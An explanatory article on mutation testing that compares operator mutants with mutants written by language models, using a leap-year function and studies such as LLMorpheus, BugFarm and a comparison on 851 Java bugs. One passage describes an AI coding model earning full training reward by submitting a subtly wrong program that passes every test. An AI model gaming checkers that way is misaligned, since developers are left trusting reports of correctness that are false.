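# Mutants written by language models as tests of test suites

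## What mutation testing measures, and what it can miss

Mutation testing measures how well a program's test suite detects faults. A test suite is a collection of small tests, each of which runs part of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the one the programmer expects. A mutation testing tool makes many copies of the program, puts a small fault in each and runs the test suite on all of them. Each faulty copy is called a mutant. The suite kills a mutant if at least one test fails on it. If every test passes, the mutant survives, which suggests that the suite could also miss a real fault of the same kind.

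For decades, nearly all mutants came from fixed rules called mutation operators, such as "replace a plus sign with a minus sign". Mutants made this way are called operator mutants. Jia and Harman (2011), in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, trace the idea of mutation testing to a 1971 student paper by Richard Lipton and the start of the field to papers from the late 1970s. Language models now write mutants too. They can make any change to the code, and some of their mutants resemble real bugs more closely than operator mutants do. But these mutants may not expose weaknesses in a test suite that operator mutants would miss.

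### A leap-year function and its mutants

The Gregorian calendar has a leap year every four years, but skips century years unless 400 divides them. With `%` standing for the remainder after division, a programmer can write the rule like this:

`y % 4 == 0 and (y % 100 != 0 or y % 400 == 0)`

Suppose the specification applies this rule to every year from 1 onwards, including those before the calendar came into use in 1582. The programmer writes three tests, which check that 2024 is a leap year and that 2023 and 1900 are not.

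A common first check on a test suite is code coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests execute. Coverage is complete here because any one of the tests runs the function's only line. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021), a study of mutation testing at Google, points out that coverage measures only whether code ran, not how well the tests check what it did.

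Mutation operators give a harder test. Gay and Salahirad (2023), in *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?*, work with 31 of them for Java. Some need a particular language feature, but many of the common ones need only an expression like the one above. Four families apply to it. They add one to a constant or subtract one from it; replace a comparison operator with another from `==`, `!=`, `<`, `<=`, `>` and `>=`; replace `and` with `or`, or the reverse; or replace an arithmetic operator, here always `%`, with addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Making each possible change on its own gives 41 mutants.

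| Operator family | Example | Mutants | Killable | Killed by 2024, 2023, 1900 | Killed once 2000 is added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant plus or minus one | `400` to `401` | 12 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| Comparison replacement | `==` to `<` | 15 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| Logical replacement | `or` to `and` | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Arithmetic replacement | `%` to `+` | 12 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| Total | | 41 | 38 | 29 | 38 |

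No test can kill the remaining three. Changing `y % 4 == 0` to `y % 4 <= 0` makes no difference, because the remainder is never negative. The same goes for `<=` in the last comparison and for `>` in place of `!=` in the middle one. These are equivalent mutants, which differ from the original in text but behave the same on every input. They have been a problem for mutation testing from the start. Jia and Harman explain that no program can find all of them, because program equivalence is undecidable. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) proved in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* that no procedure can always generate tests to kill every non-equivalent mutant. Such a procedure would also decide equivalence, since one could run the two programs on those tests and see whether they agree.

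The mutation score is the share of usable mutants that the suite kills, ideally with the equivalent ones left out. The three tests kill 29 of 38, a score of 76%. In practice nobody knows the exact denominator. In *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, for example, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) discard mutants that do not compile or have duplicate text, then treat the remaining equivalent ones as too few to matter. Leaving equivalent mutants in the count for the leap-year function would limit the best possible score to 38 out of 41, or 93%.

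All nine killable operator mutants that survive the three tests change the last condition, the one about 400. One changes 400 to 401, which makes 2000 an ordinary year. It survives because none of the three tests uses a year divisible by 400.

A language model told to write a plausible bug might leave out the 400 rule altogether, and its mutant would survive too. A programmer is more likely to forget the rule than to type 401 by accident, but the operators expose the same gap in the suite. One new test, the year 2000, kills the model's mutant and all nine surviving operator mutants. Six of those nine give the same answer as the model's mutant for every year. If the last `==` becomes `<`, for example, the final condition can never hold and the 400 rule has no effect.

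Developers use surviving mutants as prompts for new tests. Google's tool, which had generated almost 15 million mutants by 2021, displays survivors as comments during code review, at most one per line. Petrović and colleagues found that the median change had one surviving mutant displayed when review began and none when it ended. The more often the tool had reported mutants in a file, the fewer survived in later changes to that file, so the benefit went beyond the mutants that developers had seen.

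### Why small faults might be enough

With 2000 added, the leap-year suite has a perfect mutation score. Whether that score justifies trusting the suite depends on two assumptions from the 1970s. The competent programmer hypothesis holds that programmers write correct or nearly correct code, so a few small edits would fix most faults. The coupling effect covers larger faults. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) observed in *Hints on Test Data Selection* that tests which uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too. If both assumptions hold, a tool only needs to plant simple faults.

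The coupling effect has the better evidence, at least for one kind of complex fault. Jia and Harman describe experiments in which Offutt found that tests that killed mutants with a single change also killed over 99% of mutants with two or three changes. But all of those changes came from mutation operators, and a real bug need not be a combination of such changes. Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2017) make this distinction in *The Theory of Composite Faults*, where they write that earlier research had confirmed coupling among mutants but not the general claim about complex faults.

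They also worked out how often one fault should hide another. Their model splits a program into two steps, with a fault in each. A test input makes the first step pass a wrong value to the second, which is equally likely to be any function with the right types. If the second step has *n* possible outputs, it returns the correct one by accident, hiding the fault from the test, with probability 1/*n*. For steps that return text or large numbers, this almost never happens. For a step that returns only true or false, the test misses the fault half the time in this model. Across 25 real projects, tests that detected a fault alone still detected it in combination with others more than 99% of the time, far more often than in that worst case.

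One change can easily mask another in the leap-year function. Changing 400 to 401 makes the function misclassify 2000. If `!=` in the middle comparison also becomes `>=`, every year satisfies that condition, and the function classifies 2000 correctly again. The suite still kills this double mutant because it also tests 1900.

There is less agreement about the competent programmer hypothesis. *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (2021) describes the evidence as inconclusive, and Gay and Salahirad note that real faults often span several lines and need complicated repairs. Gopinath, Görz and Groce (2022), in *Mutation Analysis*, are more confident and accept a version in which faults lie within a limited number of edits of the correct program. They also argue for rules over human judgment, because engineers who plant bugs by hand have their own ideas of which bugs are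 possible and where, while a rule applies everywhere it fits. The same objection presumably applies to a language model that chooses its own faults.

### Coupling to real bugs

Researchers can also compare mutants directly with bugs that developers have fixed, without relying on the hypotheses. A mutant is coupled to a real bug if, roughly, the same tests fail on both. Studies define coupling differently, and the percentages they report depend on the definition.

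*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) examined 357 bugs from five Java programs. For each bug, it compared pairs of test suites that differed only by the test that exposes the bug. It counted the bug as coupled if the extra test killed mutants that the rest of the suite did not, which was true of 73% of the bugs. Some of the effect comes from coverage, since a test that reaches new lines will kill mutants there whatever else it does. The extra test raised the mutation score in 59% of the pairs with equal coverage.

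Petrović and colleagues found that for 70% of 1,502 high-priority bugs at Google, the tests accompanying the fix killed at least one mutant that had survived in the buggy code. Gay and Salahirad's strongest grade of coupling is stricter. It requires every test that exposes the bug to fail on the mutant for the same reason, and no other test to fail. Of 144 bugs, 51% had such a mutant.

The bugs without a coupled mutant matter most for judging what language models could add. Just and colleagues examined their 95 such bugs by hand and found that a stronger or additional operator would have produced a coupled mutant for 32 of them. In one of these, a programmer had called `indexOf`, which finds the first occurrence of a character, where the program needed `lastIndexOf`. They could think of no suitable operator for the other 63. Adding operators also means more mutants to run. Petrović and colleagues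 cite work in which operators that swap variable and function names quadruple the number of mutants. They also say that mutation testing helps to show whether the code implements an algorithm correctly, but offers little help when the programmer has picked the wrong algorithm.

### A fault outside the operators' reach

The leap-year function can have a fault of this sort. Suppose a mutant uses the simpler rule `y % 4 == 0` for years before 1582 and the full rule from then on. It gives the right answer for 2024, 2023, 1900 and 2000, so it survives the suite with the perfect score. But it wrongly treats 1500 and eleven earlier century years as leap years. A competent programmer could well write this mutant, because Europe did use the simpler rule in those centuries. It is faulty only because the specification applies the Gregorian rule to every year.

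None of the four operator families can insert a cut-off at 1582, alone or in combination, so Offutt's 99% does not apply to this mutant. Budd and colleagues had already found a similar case. They studied decision tables, simple programs that choose actions from the answers to a list of yes-or-no conditions. They proved that, under certain assumptions, chiefly that no two rules in a table lead to the same actions, tests that kill all the small mutants also rule out every other table in the class. The proof fails without that assumption. They gave an example of two tables that agree on eight test inputs, which are enough to kill every mutant of the first table, but disagree on another input.

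Subsumption gives an exact way to compare such mutants. One killable mutant subsumes another if every test that kills the first also kills the second. The calendar mutant subsumes the operator mutant that ignores the century exception (the one with `>=` in the middle comparison), since any century year that kills the calendar mutant also kills this one. The operator mutant does not subsume the calendar mutant, because 1900 kills only the operator mutant. No other operator mutant from the four families subsumes the calendar mutant either. If one did, the test that kills it would have killed the calendar mutant as well.

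Experiments can rarely check every possible input, so *Dynamic Mutant Subsumption Analysis using LittleDarwin* (2018) distinguishes true subsumption from dynamic subsumption, which holds only relative to a given set of tests. The two can differ widely. Of the four leap-year tests, only 2000 kills the 401 mutant, and only 2000 kills the mutant without the 400 rule, so each dynamically subsumes the other. Over all years, neither subsumes the other, and their outputs first differ in the year 40100.

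A mutant that survives one suite with a perfect score may be killed by another. If the programmer had picked 1500 instead of 1900, the four tests would still have killed all 38 killable operator mutants, and they would have killed the calendar mutant too.

### Three claims about a surviving mutant

The example separates three claims that are easy to run together when someone reports that a model-written mutant survived.

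1. The mutant survives the tests. This is true even of `y % 4 <= 0`, which is equivalent to the original and contains no fault.
2. The mutant survives and is a real fault. The mutant without the 400 rule meets this standard against the first three tests. To establish it, someone has to produce an input on which the mutant breaks the specification.
3. The mutant survives tests that already kill every killable operator mutant. The calendar mutant does this against the four tests. Because an equivalent mutant would do so too, the claim is interesting only when the mutant is also a real fault.

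Many experiments use reference tests, a larger suite hidden from the mutant's author, to determine whether a surviving mutant is faulty. For test-aware mutants, a language model is given the existing tests and told to write code that passes them, so hiding the reference tests is especially important.

A real fault shows that the mutation operators left a weakness hidden only if it survives a suite that kills every mutant they generate. Even then, the result depends on which operators are in use. Google's system replaces arithmetic, logical and relational operators, inserts unary operators such as a minus sign, and removes blocks of statements. It has no mutation operator for constants, so it would never generate the 401 mutant. Killing every operator mutant is therefore a different standard at Google than in a study with 31 mutation operators.

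These distinctions matter more when a test suite serves as a checker, a program that accepts or rejects answers. Developers of AI coding systems use checkers to grade their models and to reward them during training. If a model submits the calendar mutant as its solution, it passes all four tests and earns the same reward as it would for a correct program. Training then makes similar answers more likely, and the developers can't detect the problem from the suite's perfect mutation score.

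## LLMorpheus and the first tools that let a model write the fault

From 2018 onwards, researchers tried letting a machine-learning model choose the fault instead of adding mutation operators for the bugs that existing ones miss. Among the early tools that do this, LLMorpheus, released in 2025 for JavaScript and TypeScript, offers the most direct comparison with operator mutants. Its developers ran the same test suites on both kinds of mutant and checked samples of the surviving mutants by hand.

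The models in these experiments are much weaker than current ones, so their error rates are mainly of historical interest, but the methods have lasted longer. None of these tools gave the model the program's tests, so the model could not write faults that targeted gaps in those tests.

### Running bug fixes backwards

Software projects keep a record of every change, so each bug fix leaves behind a faulty version of the code and a corrected one. Tufano, Watson and colleagues (2018), in *Learning How to Mutate Source Code from Bug-Fixes*, used such pairs to train a neural network to turn correct code into faulty code, the reverse of bug repair. Tufano, Bavota and colleagues (2020), in *DeepMutation*, built the network, trained on about 787,000 faults, into a complete tool.

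DeepMutation rewrote a whole method one token (a small unit of code, such as a name or an operator) at a time. It often produced invalid code and only worked on methods of fewer than 50 tokens. In *Learning to Construct Better Mutation Faults*, Tian, Chen and colleagues found that it produced an average of 11 mutants per source file, compared with 597 for Major, a rule-based tool for Java.

Their own tool, LEAM, followed in 2022. One part of the model predicts which one or two statements in a method to change, and another builds the change by choosing a sequence of grammar rules, which can insert, delete or partly modify a statement. Because every step follows Java's grammar, the result always parses, though it may still fail to compile for other reasons, such as a variable of the wrong type. Tian and colleagues trained LEAM on 297,029 bug fixes, which they collected by searching the descriptions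 of code changes for words such as "bug" and "fix". When LEAM generates a mutant, the model's input includes the method but not the tests that exercise it.

### µBERT: keeping the wrong guesses

µBERT does not need a collection of bugs. It uses CodeBERT, a model from Microsoft that can fill in a missing token from the code around it. Khanfir, Degiovanni and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Mutation Testing via Pre-Trained Language Models*, give the example `int a = 1;`. µBERT hides the `1`, and CodeBERT suggests `0`, `1`, `b`, `2` and `10`. The tool discards `1`, which restores the original program, and any suggestion that does not compile. The rest become mutants.

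µBERT has CodeBERT predict what a programmer would probably have written, rather than asking it for a bug, and keeps the predictions that differ from the original code. This can produce changes that depend on the program, such as `node.prev` in place of `node.next`. CodeBERT needs enough context to do this, and it normally receives up to 512 tokens. When Khanfir and colleagues cut that to about 10 on five example programs, it stopped suggesting other objects or methods from the same program.

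Replacing one token is still a small change, so µBERT also adds conditions. It can extend `a == b` to `a == b || b > 0`, then hide a token in the longer condition and have CodeBERT fill it in.

Both LEAM and µBERT did better than rule-based tools in their creators' own evaluations on real Java bugs. But those evaluations left out every mutant that survived the projects' existing test suites. Khanfir and colleagues assumed that such mutants were equivalent or irrelevant, since the projects' developers had written no tests to kill them. Leaving them out makes it easier to simulate a developer who writes tests from scratch, but it also removes the mutants that could have exposed weaknesses in the existing suites.

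### How LLMorpheus makes a mutant

Tip, Bell and Schäfer (2025), in *LLMorpheus*, asked a language model for bugs directly. Their tool works in five steps:

1. It parses the program and finds the places where it will plant faults. These are the conditions of `if`, `switch` and loop statements, the other parts of loop headers, and the functions and arguments in function calls.
2. It replaces the code at one of these places with the word PLACEHOLDER. For the call `a.m(x, y)`, it makes four versions, which hide the function `a.m`, the argument `x`, the argument `y`, or both arguments together.
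3. It sends the model up to 200 lines of the surrounding code, along with the fragment it removed, and asks for three buggy replacements. The prompt suggests changing operators, constants, variables, properties or functions. The model must also explain how each replacement would change the program's behaviour.
4. It discards replacements that do not parse, match the original or repeat an earlier suggestion.
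5. It passes the rest to a modified version of StrykerJS, a rule-based mutation testing tool for JavaScript. StrykerJS applies them one at a time, runs the tests and records whether each mutant is killed, survives or times out.

In LLMorpheus, the model writes the fault, but fixed rules determine where it can go. If a programmer writes the leap-year rule as a single `return` expression, LLMorpheus makes no mutants of it, because the expression contains no function call and is not the condition of an `if` or a loop. If the programmer puts the same expression in an `if`, the model can replace the whole condition and could produce the calendar mutant, with its cut-off at 1582.

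### Results on 13 packages

Tip and colleagues started with 25 JavaScript and TypeScript packages and kept 13. They dropped ten because StrykerJS did not work on them, one because StrykerJS needed about ten hours for it, and a file-system library because its mutants were corrupting files on their computer.

The main LLMorpheus experiment used Meta's Code Llama 34B, which returned 9,967 replacements from 3,376 prompts. LLMorpheus discarded 2,894 that did not parse, 156 that matched the original code and 205 duplicates, which left 6,712 mutants.

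| | LLMorpheus | StrykerJS's own operators |
|---|---|---|
| Mutants | 6,712 | 4,969 |
| Killed | 3,237 (48%) | 2,767 (56%) |
| Surviving | 3,155 (47%) | 1,956 (39%) |
| Timed out | 320 (5%) | 246 (5%) |
| Surviving, without the package q | 1,363 of 4,677 (29%) | 1,029 of 3,911 (26%) |
| Equivalent, among survivors checked by hand | 106 of 524 (20%) | 20 of 430 (5%) |

LLMorpheus's mutants survived more often overall than StrykerJS's, but most of the difference comes from one package. The test suite of q, a library for asynchronous programming, missed about 88% of the mutants from either tool. LLMorpheus made nearly twice as many mutants of q as StrykerJS did, probably because the package is full of function calls, so q raises LLMorpheus's overall survival rate more. Without q, the survival rates are 29% for LLMorpheus and 26% for StrykerJS.

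Equivalent mutants account for much of the remaining gap. Two of the researchers examined up to 50 survivors per package from each tool, sometimes writing extra tests to see what a change did. They judged 20% of LLMorpheus's survivors and 5% of StrykerJS's to be equivalent. A model can rewrite code without changing what it does, for example by replacing one string function with a near-identical one or passing an extra argument that the function ignores. About 40% of the equivalent mutants followed a few patterns like these, and Tip and colleagues expect that a program could filter out most of them.

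The sample gives small packages more weight than their share of the survivors. More than half of LLMorpheus's survivors came from q, where the researchers found no equivalent mutants among the 50 they checked. If each package's rate held for all its survivors, roughly 7% of LLMorpheus's survivors and 2% of StrykerJS's would be equivalent. Without q and these estimated equivalents, the test suites missed about 26% of each tool's mutants, so on this rough estimate the model's mutants were no harder to catch than the operators'.

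StrykerJS counts a timeout as a detected fault, since the mutant may have caused an endless loop, but some of the mutants that timed out in the main experiment might otherwise have survived. In the package zip-a-folder, 74 of LLMorpheus's 100 mutants timed out in that experiment and only three survived. In another run, with a setting that makes the model's answers more varied, six of 87 timed out and 33 survived.

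A non-equivalent mutant is not always a serious fault. The researchers counted a mutant as non-equivalent if it changed anything a user of the package could observe, including the wording of an error message. The remaining 80% of the sampled survivors changed behaviour in this sense, but some may not have broken any requirement.

None of the 13 suites killed every killable operator mutant, so the experiment cannot show whether the model exposed weaknesses that the operators had not. The suite for countries-and-timezones came closest, killing 134 of StrykerJS's 140 mutants. All six survivors changed the package's behaviour, as did 11 of the 29 LLMorpheus mutants that survived. Tests written to kill the six might also have killed some or all of the 11.

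The language model in LLMorpheus cost about $3.60 to run for all 13 packages. Generating the mutants took 6.6 hours, and running the tests on them took another 7.1. StrykerJS, using its own operators, needed about 3.9 hours in total.

Four other models, including Meta's newer Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, gave broadly similar results, with between 2,686 and 3,423 surviving mutants. Someone who runs such a tool twice may see different mutants, although the mutation scores stayed fairly stable. At its least random setting, Code Llama 34B produced at least 89% of its mutants in all five repeated runs on each package, but for GPT-4o mini the figure was as low as 28% on one package.

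### A mutant that StrykerJS cannot make

The package zip-a-folder compresses folders. Before it starts, it checks that it has permission to read the source folder:

`await fs.promises.access(src, fs.constants.R_OK);`

In one mutant, LLMorpheus replaced `R_OK` with `W_OK`, so that the program checks for write permission instead of read permission. StrykerJS cannot make this mutant because it has no operator that replaces one property name with another.

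To kill the mutant, a test needs a folder with read or write permission but not both. If the folder is read-only, the original program compresses it and the mutant reports an error. An ordinary temporary folder has both permissions, so a test that uses one gets the same result from both programs.

Operator mutants in the same place do not require such a test. The condition `if (!isGlob(src))` skips the check when the user supplies a file pattern such as `*.txt` instead of a folder. StrykerJS can replace the condition with `true` or `false`. A test with a file pattern would kill the `true` mutant, because the program would look for a folder with that name and fail. A test with a missing folder might kill the `false` mutant, because the program would no longer check whether the folder exists. The permission mutant behaves like the original in both tests.

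The fault is also realistic. Tip and colleagues describe a January 2022 bug report in which a user complained that the package needlessly required write access to the source folder. The developer removed that requirement the same day, and the mutant restores it.

Other mutants that StrykerJS cannot make are easy to kill. In memfs, a package that simulates a file system in memory, LLMorpheus replaced a call to `getParentPath` with a call to `getPath`. This change recreated a bug that the developers had already fixed, and it makes three of the package's tests fail. StrykerJS has 20 substitutions for function calls, such as `endsWith` for `startsWith`, but not this one.

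The memfs bug was one of 40 in a separate case study. LLMorpheus recreated 10 of them exactly and produced mutants with the same test failures for another 26. These results are evidence that the mutants can be realistic, but they do not show that they reveal gaps in a test suite, because Tip and colleagues had excluded any bug that did not make a test fail.

### BugFarm: faults that are hard for models to find

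*Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs* (Ibrahimzada, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents BugFarm, a tool that instead creates faults to challenge other machine-learning models, which try to recognise buggy code from its text or repair it automatically.

BugFarm relies on attention, the mechanism in a language model that sets how much weight each token gives to the others. It runs a Java method through a model such as CodeBERT and averages the attention that each token receives. It then selects the statements that receive the least attention, which in the experiments meant the lowest 10% of statements, and asks GPT-3.5 Turbo to plant bugs by changing only those. It keeps a result if the code parses and the changed statements are still among the least attended. This is meant to make the model process the faulty method in almost the same way as the correct one.

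In one example, a method creates a collection, fills it with converted values and returns it. LEAM and µBERT each changed the condition that checks whether the input is empty. BugFarm changed two statements, so that the new collection is set to `null` at the start and the method returns `null` at the end. The models that Ibrahimzada and colleagues tested detected and repaired the first two bugs but failed to detect or repair BugFarm's. But almost any test that uses the returned collection would fail on BugFarm's version.

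Ibrahimzada and colleagues say they do not claim that BugFarm's bugs are hard for tests to find. Across 15 Java projects, the existing tests killed about 85% of BugFarm's compilable mutants, compared with 62% of µBERT's and 59% of LEAM's. Part of the difference may come from equivalent mutants. The researchers asked 97 people with programming experience to judge a sample of 300 surviving mutants, with three people assigned to each mutant. A majority vote classed 143 of the 300 as real bugs, of which 72 came from BugFarm, 53 from µBERT and 18 from LEAM.

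### Writing faults without the tests

LLMorpheus's standard instructions describe the model as an expert in mutation testing and explain what a surviving mutant means. When Tip and colleagues replaced these instructions with a generic description of a programming assistant, the share of mutants that survived fell only from 47% to 46%. The explanation was unlikely to help the model find gaps in the tests, because the prompt did not include the tests.

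The other tools gave their models even less information. CodeBERT received only the code around a missing token, with no instruction to create a fault. LEAM's model and GPT-3.5 Turbo in BugFarm each received a single method. BugFarm also removed the documentation comments, which often describe what a method should do.

For the leap-year function, withholding the tests from the model would make a large difference. A model given the four tested years, 2024, 2023, 1900 and 2000, could use the fact that they all come after 1582 to plant a fault in earlier years. Without them, it could still write the calendar mutant, but it would have no basis for predicting that the tests would miss it.

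## A comparison on 851 real Java bugs

LLMorpheus's developers checked whether it could recreate 40 known bugs. *On the Use of Large Language Models in Mutation Testing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares model-based and rule-based tools on 851 real Java bugs. A later version of the study adds newer models and two more tools, BugFarm and LLMorpheus.

Of the 851 bugs, 605 come from Defects4J, a collection of bugs from open-source projects. Developers fixed these 605 between 2006 and 2019. The other 246 come from ConDefects, a collection of faulty answers to problems from AtCoder, a programming contest. Each bug has a fixed version and at least one bug-triggering test, which fails on the buggy version and passes on the fixed one.

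The rule-based tools were Major and PIT, another widely used tool for Java. The older machine-learning tools were LEAM and µBERT. The researchers ran BugFarm and LLMorpheus with OpenAI's GPT-4o and with DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They also wrote their own prompt, LLMut, and tried it with seven models. The prompt contains a whole method, the code to change, six example bugs from a separate collection, and an instruction to write one mutant per line.

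Every tool inserted its faults into the fixed code, within three lines of where the bug had been. This made the comparison between tools fair, but it relied on the bug's location, which a developer looking for unknown bugs would not know.

### Measuring resemblance to a bug

The study's main measures all compare the tests that fail on a mutant with the tests that fail on the real bug.

- The real-bug detection rate is the share of bugs for which a bug-triggering test kills at least one mutant. Despite the name, no tool had to find a bug that was still unknown.
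- The coupling rate is the share of mutants that a bug-triggering test kills, leaving out duplicates and mutants that do not compile. Other tests may kill the mutant too, so this is a looser standard than Gay and Salahirad's strongest grade.
- The Ochiai coefficient measures how far the two sets of failing tests overlap. If *m* tests fail on the mutant, *b* tests fail on the bug and *c* tests fail on both, the coefficient is *c* / √(*m* × *b*). It runs from 0, for no overlap, to 1, when exactly the same tests fail.

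Suppose the programmer of the leap-year function had originally forgotten the 400 rule, then added it along with a test for the year 2000. The suite now has four tests, for 2024, 2023, 1900 and 2000, and only the last is bug-triggering. Three mutants of the fixed function give very different results:

| Mutant | Tests that fail | Coupled to the bug? | Ochiai coefficient | Survives without the 2000 test? |
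|---|---|---|---|---|
| `400` changed to `401` | 2000 | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| Function always answers "not a leap year" | 2024 and 2000 | Yes | 1 / √(2 × 1) = 0.71 | No |
| Calendar mutant, with its cut-off at 1582 | None | No | Undefined (0/0) | Yes |

A coefficient of 1 shows only that the mutant and the bug make the same tests fail, although Wang, Chen and colleagues describe such a mutant as semantically equal to the bug. The 401 mutant, for example, is not the same fault as the missing 400 rule.

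### Results by tool

| Tool and model | Mutants | Bugs detected | Coupling rate | Mutation score | Compiled | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIT | 340,728 | 40.1% | 23.5% | 0.54 | 100% | 0% |
| Major | 20,831 | 66.9% | 38.9% | 0.52 | 97% | 0% |
| LEAM | 36,505 | 63.9% | 38.1% | 0.65 | 44.5% | 2.3% |
| µBERT | 12,946 | 60.5% | 47.3% | 0.68 | 26.5% | 1.7% |
| BugFarm, GPT-4o | 13,068 | 58.6% | 47.9% | 0.76 | 74.1% | 7.5% |
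| BugFarm, DeepSeek-V3 | 13,896 | 58.9% | 48.0% | 0.79 | 77.5% | 4.5% |
| LLMorpheus, GPT-4o | 20,043 | 68.5% | 51.7% | 0.75 | 67.8% | 7.1% |
| LLMorpheus, DeepSeek-V3 | 21,356 | 69.3% | 52.0% | 0.76 | 68.1% | 6.9% |
| LLMut, GPT-4o | 31,945 | 89.9% | 50.6% | 0.74 | 76.4% | 7.8% |
| LLMut, DeepSeek-V3 | 33,596 | 91.1% | 50.8% | 0.75 | 77.6% | 7.5% |

The researchers summarise these results with pooled detection rates of 76.47% for tools based on large language models and 41.64% for rule-based tools. The rule-based figure is misleading because it matches an average of PIT and Major weighted by their numbers of mutants, and PIT made 16 times as many as Major. On its own, Major detected 66.9% of the bugs, more than BugFarm and within three percentage points of LLMorpheus.

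LLMut is clearly ahead, most likely because it can change any line, while LLMorpheus and BugFarm can plant faults only in certain places. The choice of model does not explain the lead, since all three tools used the same two models. Changing the prompt also had little effect. On a subset of 306 bugs, LLMut's detection rate stayed between 83% and 86% when the researchers removed the example bugs, removed the surrounding method or added the whole source file.

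LLMut detected fewer bugs with a weak model. With StarChat, an open model from 2023, it detected only 38.5% of them.

Model-written mutants were also more varied. With DeepSeek-V3, LLMut's changes introduced 49 new types of syntax element, such as a function call or a cast, while Major's introduced two. Rule-based tools can also be made more varied. *Tailored Mutants Fit Bugs Better* (Allamanis, Barr and colleagues, 2016) introduced operators that replace a name with another of the right type from the same program, or a constant with one used elsewhere in the project. Together with traditional operators, these produced mutants coupled to 80% of 253 real bugs, but the new operators also quadrupled the number of mutants.

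The study's Ochiai results are harder to interpret. For 14 of the 15 combinations of tool and model, the reported average coefficient exactly equals the share of the 851 bugs with a "high" coefficient, meaning at least 0.8. For example, LLMut with DeepSeek-V3 has 509 such bugs and a reported average of 59.8%, which is 509 divided by 851. The reported averages are probably the share of bugs with at least one very similar mutant, rather than the average similarity of the mutants. If so, LLMut with DeepSeek-V3 still leads, with 60% of bugs, but Major (35%) is ahead of LLMorpheus (24% to 26%).

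### Known bugs and unequal numbers of mutants

The Defects4J bugs and their fixes were public long before the models were trained, so a model might reproduce a bug from its training data instead of creating a new one. The researchers therefore added ConDefects, whose bugs date from March to June 2024. GPT-4o's training data ends earlier, in October 2023, but DeepSeek-V3 came out later and could have been trained on these bugs.

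| Bugs detected | Defects4J | ConDefects |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 71% | 56% |
| LLMorpheus, GPT-4o | 76% | 50% |
| LLMut, GPT-4o | 92% | 85% |

LLMut's lead over Major is larger on the newer bugs, so memorisation is unlikely to explain it. LLMorpheus, however, is ahead of Major only on the older bugs. Memorisation could explain this, or contest programs could have fewer bugs in the places LLMorpheus changes.

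The ranking of the tools by exact copies of real bugs reverses in a similar way. On Defects4J, LLMut with GPT-4o produced 63 exact copies and Major produced 22. On ConDefects, LLMut produced 25 and Major produced 92. Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that leakage had little influence on their results. But the contest bugs in ConDefects may also be closer to the mutants that operators produce. If so, the comparison can't isolate the effect of memorization.

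A tool that makes more mutants has more chances to match a bug. To correct for this, the researchers drew ten random samples of 11,397 mutants from each tool. LLMut with DeepSeek-V3 still detected 89.2% of the bugs, compared with 68.8% for Major and 67.5% to 68.5% for LLMorpheus. Major's rate is higher than the 66.9% reported for its full set, which is impossible for a random sample of the same mutants. At least one of these figures must be wrong, so the small difference between Major and LLMorpheus is unreliable.

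### Mutants that cannot be used

A larger share of the model-based tools' mutants was unusable. About a quarter of LLMut's mutants and a third of LLMorpheus's did not compile. In a sample of 384 non-compiling mutants from GPT models, the most common cause was a call to a method that does not exist (27%), followed by broken code structure, such as unmatched brackets (23%). Discarding these mutants and the duplicates is easy but takes time. The model-based tools also generated mutants more slowly. LLMut with GPT-4o took 1.3 seconds per mutant, compared with 0.08 seconds for Major.

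Equivalent mutants take more effort to deal with, because a person has to examine them. Two of the researchers checked about 95 survivors from each tool. They judged 3 of PIT's and 4 of Major's to be equivalent, compared with 9 to 13 for BugFarm, LLMorpheus and LLMut with GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3. These rates are all below the 20% that Tip and colleagues found among LLMorpheus's survivors in JavaScript.

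### Why fewer model-written mutants survived

With GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3, the model-based tools have mutation scores of 0.74 to 0.79, compared with 0.52 for Major and 0.54 for PIT. The tests killed about three-quarters of the model-written mutants and only about half of the operator mutants. The test suites were the same for every tool, so the higher scores come from differences in the mutants, not better tests. Wang, Chen and colleagues say the lower scores show that the operator mutants are harder to detect.

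This is a serious limitation for finding gaps in a test suite, because only surviving mutants reveal them. The result differs from the LLMorpheus experiment in JavaScript, where the two kinds of mutant survived about equally often outside one package.

The researchers then sorted the non-equivalent survivors in their samples by the reason they survived:

- No test executed the changed code. This was true of 46% of Major's survivors, 54% of LLMut's with DeepSeek-V3 and 73% of BugFarm's with GPT-4o.
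- A test executed the code, but the change had no effect on the program's state for that input. This accounted for 33% of Major's survivors, 19% of LLMut's with DeepSeek-V3 and 57% of LLMorpheus's with the same model. The calendar mutant would belong here.
- The change altered the program's state, but no test checked the part that changed. This explained 22% of Major's survivors and 27% of LLMut's with DeepSeek-V3.

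Wang, Chen and colleagues argue that surviving mutants in unexecuted code are especially useful because they encourage developers to test more of the program. But a coverage tool finds unexecuted code with less work and without any mutants. Petrović and colleagues explain that Google's mutation testing system plants faults only in lines that tests execute, because Google's coverage tool already reports the rest.

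Combining the samples with each tool's survival rate gives a rough estimate of the share of mutants that exposed a weakness that coverage would miss, meaning mutants that survived in executed code and were not equivalent. The share was about 25% for Major and 24% for PIT, but only 15% to 16% for LLMorpheus, 9% to 10% for LLMut with GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3, and 6% to 7% for BugFarm. Operator mutants did better by this measure, and although the samples are small, the gap between Major and LLMut is large.

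### Resembling a bug and finding a missing test

In the study, the developers had already found the bugs, and the tests that expose them were already in the suite. A high detection rate therefore shows that those tests kill at least one mutant for most of the bugs, but not that the mutants would have led anyone to write the tests. *Test vs Mutant* (2026), which presents a system for generating tests, nevertheless cites the study to support the claim that model-written mutants are more "effective at revealing bugs" than those from conventional tools.

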